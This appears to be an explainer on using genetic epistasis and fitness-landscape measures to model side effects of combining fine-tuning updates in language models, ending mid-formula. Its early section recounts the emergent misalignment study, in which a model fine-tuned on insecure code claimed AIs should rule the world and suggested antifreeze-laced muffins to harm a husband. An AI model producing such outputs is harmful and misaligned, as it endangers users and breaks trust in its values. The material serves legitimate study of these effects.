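# Epistasis and landscape ruggedness as models of the side effects of fine-tuning

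## What are the side effects of fine-tuning, and why compare them with mutations?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually to suit it to a particular job. It often changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. When developers combine several fine-tuned changes in one model, the model can also behave in ways that none of the changes caused alone. Similarly, the effect of a genetic mutation often depends on which other mutations the organism carries. William Bateson and his collaborators coined the word epistasis for this dependence in 1907. Biologists have since developed ways to measure epistasis and the ruggedness, or irregularity, that it gives to the path of evolution. Whether those measures also work for fine-tuned language models is an open question.

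### Weights, updates and merged models

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. A large model has billions of them. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using far less data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of fine-tuning a medical model to look for diagnostic markers in radiology scans. The slight change that fine-tuning makes to the weights is called the update.

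An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, so one can write it as a vector and do arithmetic with it. In the notation of *Model Merging* (2026), the task vector for a task t is

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

where θ_pre stands for the weights of the pretrained (base) model and θ_t for the weights after fine-tuning on task t. Suppose some weight has the value 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after fine-tuning on code and 0.48 after fine-tuning on medicine. The two task vectors then have the entries +0.03 and −0.02 at that position. Adding both to the base gives 0.51, a value that neither fine-tuning run arrived at.

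Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction is "low-rank", meaning that it can be written as the product of two much smaller tables. For a 5,000-by-5,000 table of weights, a rank-32 correction needs a 5,000-by-32 table and a 32-by-5,000 table, so training learns 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. People store and share these corrections as small files called adapters. Anyone with the same base model can attach or remove them, which makes them convenient for experiments. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), for instance, studies publicly released adapters that each have an ability from their training and a measurable one that the training never aimed at. It measures how much of each ability remains when adapters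 are combined.

There are two ways to combine the effects of several fine-tuning datasets in one model. Model merging combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models, in the simplest version by adding their task vectors to the base model. In their survey, Song and Zheng (2026) stress that merging needs no additional training, which is much of its appeal. Joint training pools the datasets and fine-tunes one model on them. The two methods can produce quite different models from the same data. In joint training, every step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier data, so if one task disturbs another, later steps can partly repair the damage, whereas merging has no later steps. Merging researchers use the term "interference" for the resulting loss of performance. "Interaction" is a broader term that also covers updates that do better together than their separate effects would suggest,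 or that do something different. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a case of something different, in which merging adapters can bring back latent traces of step-by-step reasoning because the adapters conflict in the model's final layers.

### The insecure-code experiment

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the fine-tuning was not supposed to produce. The case that drew the most attention to the subject dates from February 2025 and involved only one update. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, which was then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. Their dataset held 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for code, such as a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure.

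The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. According to Quanta Magazine, the first hint of anything else came when the researchers asked the model to rate itself, and it gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its own alignment (roughly, its agreement with human values and goals) 40 out of 100. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, but harmless questions brought out strange behaviour. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should rule the world. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. The training data contained only code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

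*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the scoring, in which a second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. On this test, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples over 8 selected questions, and in 6% over 48 questions they had fixed in advance. GPT-4o that was not fine-tuned on the insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers.

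The 20% and 6% figures describe the same experiment. A misalignment rate depends on the questions and the judge as well as the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate also depends on the judge's threshold, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. Testing whether the side effects of two updates add up therefore requires asking every model the same questions and grading the answers in the same way.

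Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests to ask for it as material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. The text to be learned was nearly identical, so the insecure code by itself cannot be the cause. The two versions differed in the apparent intent of whoever was supplying the code. Another comparison suggests that the fine-tuning did more than weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Models that the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much less often than the insecure-code models did.

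The result depends on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini hardly showed it at all unless the question asked for code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect on GPT-4o but found it uncommon among open models. In Nadaf's own runs on a model with 14 billion weights, the teaching-material version was no better than the original. Mutations behave similarly, in that the same change can have a different effect against a different background (everything else already present in the genome or the model).

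*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey, one whose design was recorded beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that some of it can be predicted from the base model, because the questions whose internal representations are closest to the training data tend to get the worst answers. This finding concerns one dataset at a time, and it leaves open what happens when a second update is added to the first.

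### Mutations, traits and landscapes

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA. For example, many adults can drink milk without trouble because they carry a mutation that keeps the gene for a milk-digesting enzyme active after early childhood. An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries, and a trait is an observable or measurable characteristic. Someone with one A variant and one O variant of the ABO blood group gene has the genotype AO and the trait of type A blood. Someone with the genotype AA also has type A blood, so one cannot always infer the genotype from the trait.

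Some genes act independently of each other. The ABO gene is on chromosome 9, and the Rh gene, which makes a blood type "positive" or "negative", is on chromosome 1. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) uses them as its example of independence, since a mutation that affects one blood group does not alter the other. Epistasis occurs when genes are not independent in this way. For example, a gene for total baldness hides the effect of a gene for brown hair, so a change to the hair-colour gene that would be visible in a person with hair has no visible effect in a bald person.

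Epistasis now means any interaction between the effects of mutations. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) points out that identifying an interaction requires first defining what the absence of one would look like. The usual baseline is that effects add. If one mutation raises a measurement by 2 and another raises it by 3, the two together should raise it by 5, and any departure from 5 counts as epistasis.

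Pleiotropy, which is easy to confuse with epistasis, means that one mutation affects two or more traits. For example, the gene variants that give people red hair also tend to give them pale skin and freckles. Epistasis requires at least two mutations and can show up in a single trait.

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. Each possible genotype is a place on a map, and genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours. The height of each place is the genotype's fitness, or reproductive success, though biologists also draw such maps for other traits. A population that evolves by single beneficial mutations moves uphill. On a smooth landscape, every uphill path ends at the same peak. A rugged landscape has many peaks separated by valleys, and a population can get stuck on a low peak because any one mutation from there would lower its fitness.

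Epistasis creates the valleys in a fitness landscape. Consider a bacterium that could gain two genes, one to produce a toxin and one to pump the toxin out. With only the toxin gene, it would poison itself, and with only the pump gene, it would waste energy, but with both it would kill its competitors and thrive. Because each gene is harmful on its own, testing them separately would wrongly suggest that the pair is harmful too.

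### The proposal

In the comparison with language models, each update corresponds to a mutation, the base model plus any added updates to a genotype, and a measured behaviour, such as the rate of misaligned answers, to a trait. If updates behave like mutations in the relevant ways, developers might be able to use measures of epistasis and ruggedness to judge when they can predict the effect of combined updates from each update's effect alone.

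Ten adapters for one base model, each either attached or not, make 1,024 possible models. If their effects simply add, eleven measurements (the base model, and the base with each adapter on its own) are enough to predict all the others. In the worst case, there are also 1,013 separate interaction terms, and finding them requires testing every model. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between, and where they lie determines how confident we can be that two adapters found harmless separately are also harmless together.

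The insecure-code experiment is an awkward fit for the epistasis analogy because it involved only one update. In genetic terms, it is a case of pleiotropy, since a change aimed at coding also altered many unrelated behaviours. Epistasis between updates cannot be measured until someone adds a second one. Biology does have parallels for a small change with a large and distant effect. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which altering the pathways that regulate eye development made fruit flies grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The fly already had the plan for an eye, so the intervention did not have to supply one. Similarly, a model that learns a villain's manner from 6,000 pieces of code may already have had the pattern for it, but knowing this is not enough by itself to predict the effects of combining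 updates.

Mutations also arise regardless of whether they will be useful, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once to fit a dataset. Because of this difference, regularities that biologists have found among mutations may not hold among fine-tuning updates. One can still compare the combined effect of several updates with the sum of their separate effects.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply epistasis or ruggedness by name to fine-tuned weights, though a few papers come close. In *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) set entries in a model's weight matrices to the matrix's largest or smallest values, which they called mutations, to find out which parameters serve which functions. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) went further by testing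 whether the effects of several changes add up. They suppressed rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model pretrained on DNA sequences, and found what they call a super-additive pair interaction, in which removing two rows together did more damage than the sum of removing each separately. But their changes were deletions from a pretrained model, not updates learned through fine-tuning.

The same quantity is fairly common in machine learning under other names. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls it cross-interaction. In one of its cases, GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to pick a later year to complete a range of dates. Disabling one internal block lowers the margin between right and wrong answers by 0.374, and disabling a different one lowers it by 0.517. Disabling both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. This happens because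 the functions of the two blocks overlap, so each matters more once the other is gone. For fine-tuning itself, Nadaf compares a model trained jointly on bad data from four domains with the result expected from four separate updates, and calls the excess superadditivity. Genetics might add the theory that biologists have built around such numbers, in particular on when an apparent interaction comes only from the scale of measurement, and on when pairs are enough to predict larger combinations.

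## How do biologists measure epistasis and ruggedness?

Detecting epistasis between two mutations takes four measurements: one of an organism with neither mutation, one with each mutation alone, and one with both. Biologists label the four genotypes 00, 10, 01 and 11. The first digit shows whether mutation A is absent (0) or present (1), and the second digit does the same for mutation B. If f stands for fitness, or for whatever trait they measure instead, the pairwise interaction is

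ε = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

Epistasis, ε, is the effect of two mutations together minus the sum of their separate effects, all measured from 00, the genotype with neither mutation. Suppose, with invented values, that f(00) = 0, f(10) = 2, f(01) = 1 and f(11) = 0.5. If the effects added, the double mutant would have a value of 3. Its value is 0.5, so ε = 0.5 − 3 = −2.5.

An interaction can appear when f is measured on one scale and vanish on another. *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes* (Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues, 2015) applies the formula to the logarithm of fitness, so mutations whose effects on fitness multiply count as independent.

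### When a helpful mutation turns harmful

In the example, A adds 2 on its own but subtracts 0.5 when B is present. B adds 1 on its own but subtracts 1.5 when A is present. Each mutation's effect changes sign when the other is present, which is called reciprocal sign epistasis.

Changing only the value of the double mutant gives milder kinds of epistasis. If f(11) were 1.5, A would help in both backgrounds (+2 and +0.5), while B would switch from +1 to −0.5. Because only B's effect changes sign, this is sign epistasis but not reciprocal sign epistasis. If f(11) were 2.5, both mutations would help in both backgrounds, but each would help less when the other was present. Szendro, Schenk and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes*, call this magnitude epistasis. It changes how much fitness each step adds but leaves every uphill route open, whereas sign epistasis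 blocks some routes for a population that can only take steps that raise its fitness.

Biologists can't tell which kind of epistasis is present from the size of ε alone. If A alone added 20 and B alone added 10, an ε of −2.5 would put the double mutant at 27.5, and each mutation would help with or without the other. Reciprocal sign epistasis can also occur with a positive ε, as with the bacterium's toxin and pump genes, which are each harmful alone but beneficial together.

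### Interactions among three or more mutations

With a third mutation, C, the interaction between A and B may itself depend on whether C is present. Third-order epistasis is the change in ε when C is added:

ε(ABC) = [f(111) − f(101) − f(011) + f(001)] − [f(110) − f(100) − f(010) + f(000)]

Suppose C adds 1 to each of the genotypes 00, 10 and 01, but adds 3.5 to 11. With C present, the four values become 1, 3, 2 and 4. A now adds 2 and B adds 1 whether or not the other is present, so ε is 0. Without C it was −2.5, so the third-order term is +2.5. A prediction based on all the single and double mutants would give 1.5 for the triple mutant, but its actual value is 4.

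Higher-order terms are defined the same way, so a fourth-order term is the change in a third-order term when a fourth mutation is added. Ten mutations have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four. Counting every order from two to ten gives 1,013 interaction terms, which is also the number that ten adapters could have.

### The Walsh expansion

All the effects so far start from one reference genotype, 00, which for a real organism would usually be the wild type (the ordinary, unmutated form). The alternative is to average each effect over all the backgrounds in the study. The standard tool for this is the Walsh expansion. It codes the absence of a mutation as −1 and its presence as +1, and writes the value of every genotype as a sum:

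f = c₀ + c_A·x_A + c_B·x_B + c_AB·x_A·x_B

Here x_A is +1 if A is present and −1 if it is absent, and likewise for x_B. The coefficients for the example are:

- c₀ = 0.875, the average of the four values.
- c_A = 0.375, half the average effect of A. That average is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.
- c_B = −0.125, half the average effect of B. That average is (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25.
- c_AB = −0.625, a quarter of ε.

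For the double mutant, both x's are +1, so the sum is 0.875 + 0.375 − 0.125 − 0.625 = 0.5, as it should be. With more mutations, the expansion has one coefficient for each mutation, each pair, each triple and so on.

Measured from 00, the same landscape has the coefficients 0, 2, 1 and −2.5. Both sets of coefficients reproduce all four values exactly, and one can convert either into the other. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) showed that several competing definitions of epistasis are versions of a single weighted form of this expansion. But the two sets measure different things. B is beneficial when added to 00 (+1), but its average effect is negative (−0.25). Deciding whether to add B to that particular organism requires the first number, while the second is more useful for describing the landscape as a whole.

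Average effects also depend on which mutations the study includes. Adding C to the example raises the average effect of A from 0.75 to 1.375, although the effect of A on the reference genotype is still 2.

The squares of the Walsh coefficients, leaving out c₀, add up to the variance of the landscape, which is not true of the reference-based coefficients. Biologists can therefore calculate what share of the variance comes from single effects, from pairs, and from each higher order. In the example, single effects contribute 0.375² + 0.125² = 0.156 and the pair contributes 0.625² = 0.391, so 29% of the variance is additive and 71% comes from the interaction.

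Such percentages should be compared with the share expected by chance. If the values of all genotypes were random numbers, the variance would on average be spread evenly over the coefficients. Two mutations have two single coefficients and one pair coefficient, so on average 67% of the variance would be additive. The additive share would be 27% with four mutations (4 out of 15 coefficients) and about 1% with ten. A high additive share in a very small landscape is therefore weak evidence that effects add.

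### Measures of ruggedness

In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025), Huang, Zhou and Li surveyed 1,673 papers and chose 20 measures of a landscape's shape. They also found that machine-learning models predict fitness less accurately on rugged landscapes, so the measures give some indication of how far one can extrapolate from known genotypes to new ones.

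The most intuitive measure is the number of peaks, which are genotypes fitter than all their one-mutation neighbours. The example has two peaks, 10 and 01, the most that two mutations allow, since neighbours cannot both be peaks. A peak count depends only on the ranking of the genotypes, so a dip of 0.01 between two peaks counts as much as a dip of 100, and magnitude epistasis does not affect the count. It also does not measure how high the peaks are or how easily a population can reach them.

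A more local measure is the share of reciprocal sign epistasis. Biologists take every pair of mutations in every available background, which gives a set of four-genotype squares, and calculate the fraction of squares that show the reciprocal pattern. The example has only one square, and it is reciprocal, so the share is 100%. Adding C gives six squares, of which one is reciprocal, so the share falls to one in six.

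Szendro and colleagues describe reciprocal sign epistasis as a prerequisite for having more than one peak. To see why, suppose a landscape has two peaks but no reciprocal sign epistasis. Every route between the peaks dips somewhere. Let g be the lowest genotype on the route whose lowest point is as high as possible. Its two neighbours on the route are both fitter than g, and each differs from it by one mutation. Let h be the genotype with both mutations. If h were less fit than both neighbours, the four genotypes would show reciprocal sign epistasis, which the landscape does not have. So h is fitter than at least one neighbour, and therefore fitter than g. Replacing g with h then gives a route with a higher lowest point, which contradicts the choice of route.

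The reverse does not hold on landscapes with more than two mutations. The example with C still contains the original reciprocal square, but its only peak is the triple mutant. Without C, a population at 10 was stuck at the value 2. Now it can acquire C, which raises the value to 3, and then B, which raises it to 4. A reciprocal square guarantees a valley between two genotypes within the square, but another mutation may provide a way around it.

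The roughness-to-slope ratio takes the sizes of effects into account. Biologists first fit the additive model that minimizes the squared errors. The slope s is the average size of the model's effects, ignoring their signs, and the roughness r is the typical (root-mean-square) error of its predictions. In the example, the best additive model starts at 0.625 and gives A an effect of 0.75 and B an effect of −0.25. Its predictions for 00, 10, 01 and 11 are 0.625, 1.375, 0.375 and 1.125, each off by 0.625. So r = 0.625, s = 0.5 and r/s = 1.25. An additive landscape has a ratio of 0.

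This ratio does not show whether an interaction closes a route by making a helpful mutation harmful or only changes the size of the mutation's benefit. In a landscape with the values 0, 1, 1 and 6, in the same order, both mutations always help, and r/s is 0.33. In a landscape with the values 0, 10, 1 and 9, B helps on its own and harms when A is present, but r/s is lower, at 0.11, because A's effect is so large.

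Evolutionary biologists often care most about the share of uphill paths. They choose a start and an end, list every order in which the mutations could accumulate, and count the orders in which each step raises fitness. In the example, both orders from 00 to 11 end with a step down, so the share is 0 out of 2. The result depends heavily on the endpoints and the trait. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* describes a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original coronavirus from that of an Omicron variant. None of the more than a trillion direct paths strengthened the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The researchers concluded that binding was the wrong trait to look at, because Omicron had spread by evading immunity. Counting only direct paths also leaves out detours, in which a population gains a mutation and later loses it.

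The last measure, autocorrelation, is how strongly each fitness value on a random walk correlates with the next. The walk can start from any genotype and changes a randomly chosen site at each step, without regard to fitness. On smooth landscapes neighbours have similar values, so the correlation is high. In the example it is −0.71, because high values alternate with low ones. Autocorrelation also depends on the number of mutations, which makes landscapes harder to compare. A perfectly additive landscape has an expected autocorrelation of 0.8 with ten equally accessible mutations but 0 with two, the same as a large random landscape. And because the walk ignores fitness, much of it may pass through regions that no evolving population would visit.

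Ferretti and colleagues propose correlating a mutation's effect in one background with its effect in a neighbouring background, instead of correlating values. This correlation, γ, is 1 without epistasis, however many mutations there are, and −0.67 in the example. But they point out that quite different landscapes can have the same γ. It is 0 on average for completely random values, and also for an equal mixture of additive pairs and reciprocal sign pairs.

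### Kauffman's NK model

To learn what values of these measures to expect, biologists compare real landscapes with artificial ones whose ruggedness they can set. The best known are those of the NK model, which the American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the 1980s. N is the number of sites that can mutate, and K is the number of other sites that influence the contribution of each site. Building a landscape takes three steps:

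1. For each of the N sites, choose K other sites at random as its partners.
2. Give each site a table of random numbers, with one entry for every combination of states of the site and its partners. With two states per site, the table has 2^(K+1) entries.
3. To find the fitness of a genotype, look up the matching entry in each site's table and add the N numbers.

A mutation at a site changes only that site's contribution and the contribution of every site that has it as a partner.

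With K = 0, each site has a table of two numbers, one for each state, so ten sites require 20 random numbers. At each site, one state is always better than the other. The only peak is the genotype with the better state at every site, and a population can reach it by improving the sites in any order.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every site is a partner of every other site. Ten sites now require 10,240 random numbers, and any mutation replaces all ten contributions with new ones. The fitness of a genotype therefore gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. Biologists call this a House of Cards landscape. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all ten of its neighbours. The probability of this is 1 in 11, so the 1,024 genotypes include about 93 peaks on average.

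*Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* explains how this result also settles an old disagreement. Sewall Wright expected landscapes to have very many peaks. Ronald Fisher, another founder of evolutionary theory, replied that a genotype with many neighbours is unlikely to be fitter than all of them. Both are right about random landscapes. As the number of sites grows, the chance that a given genotype is a peak falls towards zero, but the number of genotypes grows much faster than that chance falls, so the number of peaks still rises.

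Between the extremes, the average γ is roughly 1 − K/(N − 1), so ten sites with K = 3 give about 0.67. Real molecules seem to lie nearer the smooth end. In *How far can you go?*, Kell and Roberts (2026) cite an exhaustive study of short nucleic-acid strands that bind a target, whose results were consistent with K below 1. They also cite estimates of K between 1 and 3 for protein folding, but add that other protein landscapes appear far more rugged.

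### Landscapes that biologists have measured

The classic measured landscape is that of TEM-1 beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down certain antibiotics. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations that together make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant. These mutations can form 32 genotypes and accumulate in 120 orders. Of these orders, 102 include a step that does not increase resistance, because four of the five mutations do not help in some genetic backgrounds. According to *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017), most populations should follow only two to four of the remaining 18.

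Szendro and colleagues later compared this landscape with nine others. Because most measures change with the number of mutations, they calculated them for sets of four mutations and averaged the results. They also took the logarithm of the resistance values, which brought the TEM-1 data much closer to an additive model. The table shows three of the measured landscapes between the two theoretical extremes. The uphill paths in the table start at the genotype that differs from the fittest one at every site and end at the fittest one.

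| | Perfectly additive | *Methylobacterium*, beneficial mutations | TEM-1 | Yeast, harmful mutations | Random (House of Cards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive share of variance | 100% | 99% | 89% | 66% | 27% |
| Roughness-to-slope ratio | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 2.42 |
| Peaks | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Uphill paths out of 24 | 24 | 24 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 23% | 33% |

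The different measures gave much the same ranking of the ten landscapes, though Szendro and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of protein-folding landscapes in which different measures of roughness hardly correlated. They also found that landscapes made of mutations already known to work well together were smoother than those made of mutations chosen without regard to their combined effect. We therefore can't assume that the ruggedness of a hand-picked set is typical of the organism.

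For TEM-1, single effects account for 89% of the variance in resistance, so an additive model predicts the resistance of most genotypes fairly well. Yet 85% of the paths through the complete landscape are closed. A path is closed if even one step lowers resistance, and a small interaction can cause such a drop when the mutation's own effect is also small.

A much larger experiment complicates the link between peaks and evolution. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* for *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). The gene encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. Four possible letters at each position give 262,144 variants. The researchers grew them together in six parallel cultures with a low dose of the antibiotic, and calculated the fitness of 99.7% of them from how common each was before and after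 growth.

The landscape has 514 peaks, which Papkou and colleagues say is similar to the number on a maximally rugged random landscape. Most of them, 408, are less fit than the wild type. In simulations, more than 75% of populations still reached one of the 74 high peaks, although Wright's picture predicts that they would get stuck on low ones. A low peak can be reached by uphill paths from a median of only 28 variants, whereas a typical high peak can be reached from 69% of all variants in the connected landscape. The share of shortest paths that are uphill falls with distance from the peak, from 86% at two mutations to 21% at five and 1% at nine, but the number of possible paths grows so quickly that some uphill ones nearly always remain. From most starting points, a population can reach any of several high peaks, so chance affects which one it ends up on.

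A more rugged landscape can even make the best genotype easier to reach. Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, measured the stability of all 1,024 combinations of ten mutations in an antibody against the coronavirus. One mutation acts as a hub, changing the effects of nearly all the others. When it is present, the landscape of the other nine has more peaks, but the share of starting genotypes with an uphill route to the best one rises from very few to nearly all. The NK model does not normally produce such a hub, because it gives every site the same number of partners.

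Ruggedness can also depend on a molecule's surroundings. In *Dynamic RNA Fitness Landscapes of a Group I Ribozyme*, Peri, Gibard and colleagues (2022) measured the same 16,384 variants of a catalytic RNA molecule at eight concentrations of magnesium, which stabilises the molecule's folded shape. They found less sign epistasis at higher concentrations.

### Are protein landscapes simple?

If interactions among three or more mutations are rare, biologists can predict the effects of larger combinations by measuring only single mutations and pairs. In 2024, biologists argued sharply over whether such interactions are rare in proteins. Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 datasets from various groups in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, each covering proteins with many combinations of mutations. Single effects and pairwise interactions, passed through a simple S-shaped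 curve, explained a median of 96% of the variance and at least 92% in every dataset. The curve allows for global epistasis, in which mutations have additive effects on a hidden trait but appear to interact because the measured trait levels off.

Park and colleagues argued that earlier studies had overestimated high-order epistasis, partly by measuring all effects relative to one reference genotype. A third-order term calculated this way combines eight measurements and a fifth-order term combines 32, so measurement errors accumulate. Any peculiarity of the reference genotype also affects every term. Their method defines effects as averages over all genotypes, much as the Walsh expansion does.

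In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had helped produce some of the datasets, responded to an early version of the paper. They showed that with two variants per site, the reference-based and averaged models make identical predictions when both are fitted by ordinary least squares. They argued that the reanalysis had only described the same landscapes differently, since the original studies had mostly used such fits. They also objected to judging interactions by how much variance the interactions explain. In a simulated landscape with 12 sites, the third-order terms had the same total magnitude as the single and pairwise terms, yet including them barely increased the variance explained.

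Later that year, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, agreed that the predictions coincide but maintained that the reference-based coefficients are unreliable. They simulated a landscape without any fifth-order interactions and added a little noise. When they fitted a complete reference-based model to it, the fifth-order terms were much larger than all the others. They argued that one would expect this kind of error to produce high-order terms that are large and widespread but explain almost nothing.

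Park and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of noise, and anyone who reports a large high-order term should show that it exceeds the measurement error. Schulz and colleagues used two different methods to remove noise from a complete antibody landscape, and found real interactions up to the third order but only noise beyond it. Their result suggests that the extent of high-order interactions may vary between proteins.

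The objection to relying on variance still holds, as a toy landscape that both sides use shows. Three of its four genotypes have the value 0, and only the double mutant has the value 1. Measured from the reference genotype, neither mutation has an effect alone, so the whole effect is interaction. When effects are averaged across backgrounds, each mutation has a positive effect, and single effects account for 67% of the variance. Both descriptions are correct. But if the value 1 stood for some kind of harm, a person who tested each change separately would find none, even though single effects account for most of the variance.

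## What would count as a mutation, a genotype and a trait in a language model?

To calculate ε for a language model, we must first define the genotypes 00, 10, 01 and 11. The simplest choice is one base model and n updates, each from a separate fine-tuning run. Each update is either present or absent, so a string of n binary digits can label each of the 2^n possible models. With three updates, 000 is the base model, and 101 is the base model plus the first and third updates. Measuring a behaviour in every model gives a number for each one. These numbers form a landscape in the biologists' sense, so the same formulas apply without changes.

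| Biology | Language model |
|---|---|
| Site that can mutate | One of the n updates |
| Mutation | Adding one update |
| Genotype | The list of updates present, such as 101 |
| Wild type | The base model, 000 |
| Background | The base model plus any other updates present |
| Trait | One measured behaviour, such as the rate of misaligned answers |
| Environment | The prompts |
| Fitness landscape | The value of one behaviour in all 2^n models |
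| Pleiotropy | One update changes several behaviours |
| Epistasis | An update's effect depends on which other updates are present |

The table includes the prompts because epistasis can change with the environment. *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (Bank, 2022) shows this for organisms, and *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) finds that interactions between updates likewise depend on the prompts. The base model can be any model, including one already fine-tuned to follow instructions, but every update must start from the same base model.

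The closest biological counterpart to adding updates is a model that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In Fisher's geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with one axis for each trait. A mutation is an arrow that moves the point, and fitness falls with distance from a single best point. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, write the traits of an organism with L possible mutations as

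z = Q + s₁ξ₁ + s₂ξ₂ + … + s_Lξ_L

where Q is the wild type, each ξ is the arrow for one mutation, and each s is 1 if that mutation is present and 0 if it is absent. With the base weights in place of Q and the updates in place of the arrows, this is the formula for a merged model. The arrows always add, so epistasis arises only because fitness is a curved function of position. One difference is that Fisher's arrows change traits directly, whereas an update changes weights, and the connection from weights to behaviour is much more complicated.

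Researchers who study model merging have already tested complete sets of combinations. Kim and Wang (2026), in *HyperFix*, took eight updates to CLIP, an image-recognition model, and evaluated all 247 combinations of two or more. But their results do not form a landscape in the strict sense, which requires each update to have a fixed strength and every model to be given the same test. Their simplest method averages the updates, so each has a weight of one half in a pair and one eighth in the full set. They also score each merged model only on the tasks whose updates it contains, so the measured trait changes from one genotype to the next.

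### One pair of datasets, several combined models

An organism with mutations A and B has the same DNA whichever mutation came first, so there is only one double mutant. But developers can combine two fine-tuning datasets through weight addition (the simplest kind of merging), joint training, or sequential training, which means fine-tuning on one dataset and then the other, in either order.

These methods can produce four different versions of model 11. All four are compared with the same models 00, 10 and 01, so any difference in ε between them comes from f(11). Each method defines its own landscape, and an interaction measured in merged models may be absent from jointly trained ones. If the order of training matters, a landscape of 2^n models is too small for sequential training. Ten datasets have 1,024 subsets but 9,864,101 possible training sequences in which no dataset is repeated.

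Weight addition and joint training begin in the same way. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple kind of training in which every step uses the whole dataset. Each step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The gradient of the combined error is the sum of the two separate gradients, so after one step, adding the two updates gives exactly the same weights as joint training with a matching step size.

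The methods diverge from the second step, because joint training then starts from weights that both datasets have already changed. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between the resulting weights is, to leading order, proportional to the square of the step size and depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Real fine-tuning takes many steps. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained for about 375 steps (two passes through 3,000 examples in batches of 16). Zhou and colleagues' result therefore helps explain why merging can approximate joint training, but it doesn't justify treating the two landscapes as the same.

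In sequential training, the second run starts from a model that already contains update A, so training on B's data will generally produce a different update than it would have if the run had started from the base model. Evolution offers a partial parallel. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (Blanquart, Achaz and colleagues, 2014) used simulations to compare mutations that arose in separate populations with mutations that arose one after another in the same population. Those from separate populations tended to form rougher landscapes. The paper also cites experiments on *Methylobacterium* in which mutations from separate populations often worked badly together, because each reduced the activity of the same group of genes and two together reduced it too far.

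Once biologists have picked their mutations, however, there is again only one double mutant. One could treat sequential training the same way by subtracting model A's weights from the final model's and adding the difference to the base model, which would give the missing single mutant.

### A formula for the interaction

For weight addition, calculus shows what ε depends on. Let f be a behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, θ₀ the base weights, and Δa and Δb the two updates. If the updates are small, the effect of the first is approximately a slope term plus a curvature term:

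f(θ₀ + Δa) ≈ f(θ₀) + gᵀΔa + ½ΔaᵀHΔa

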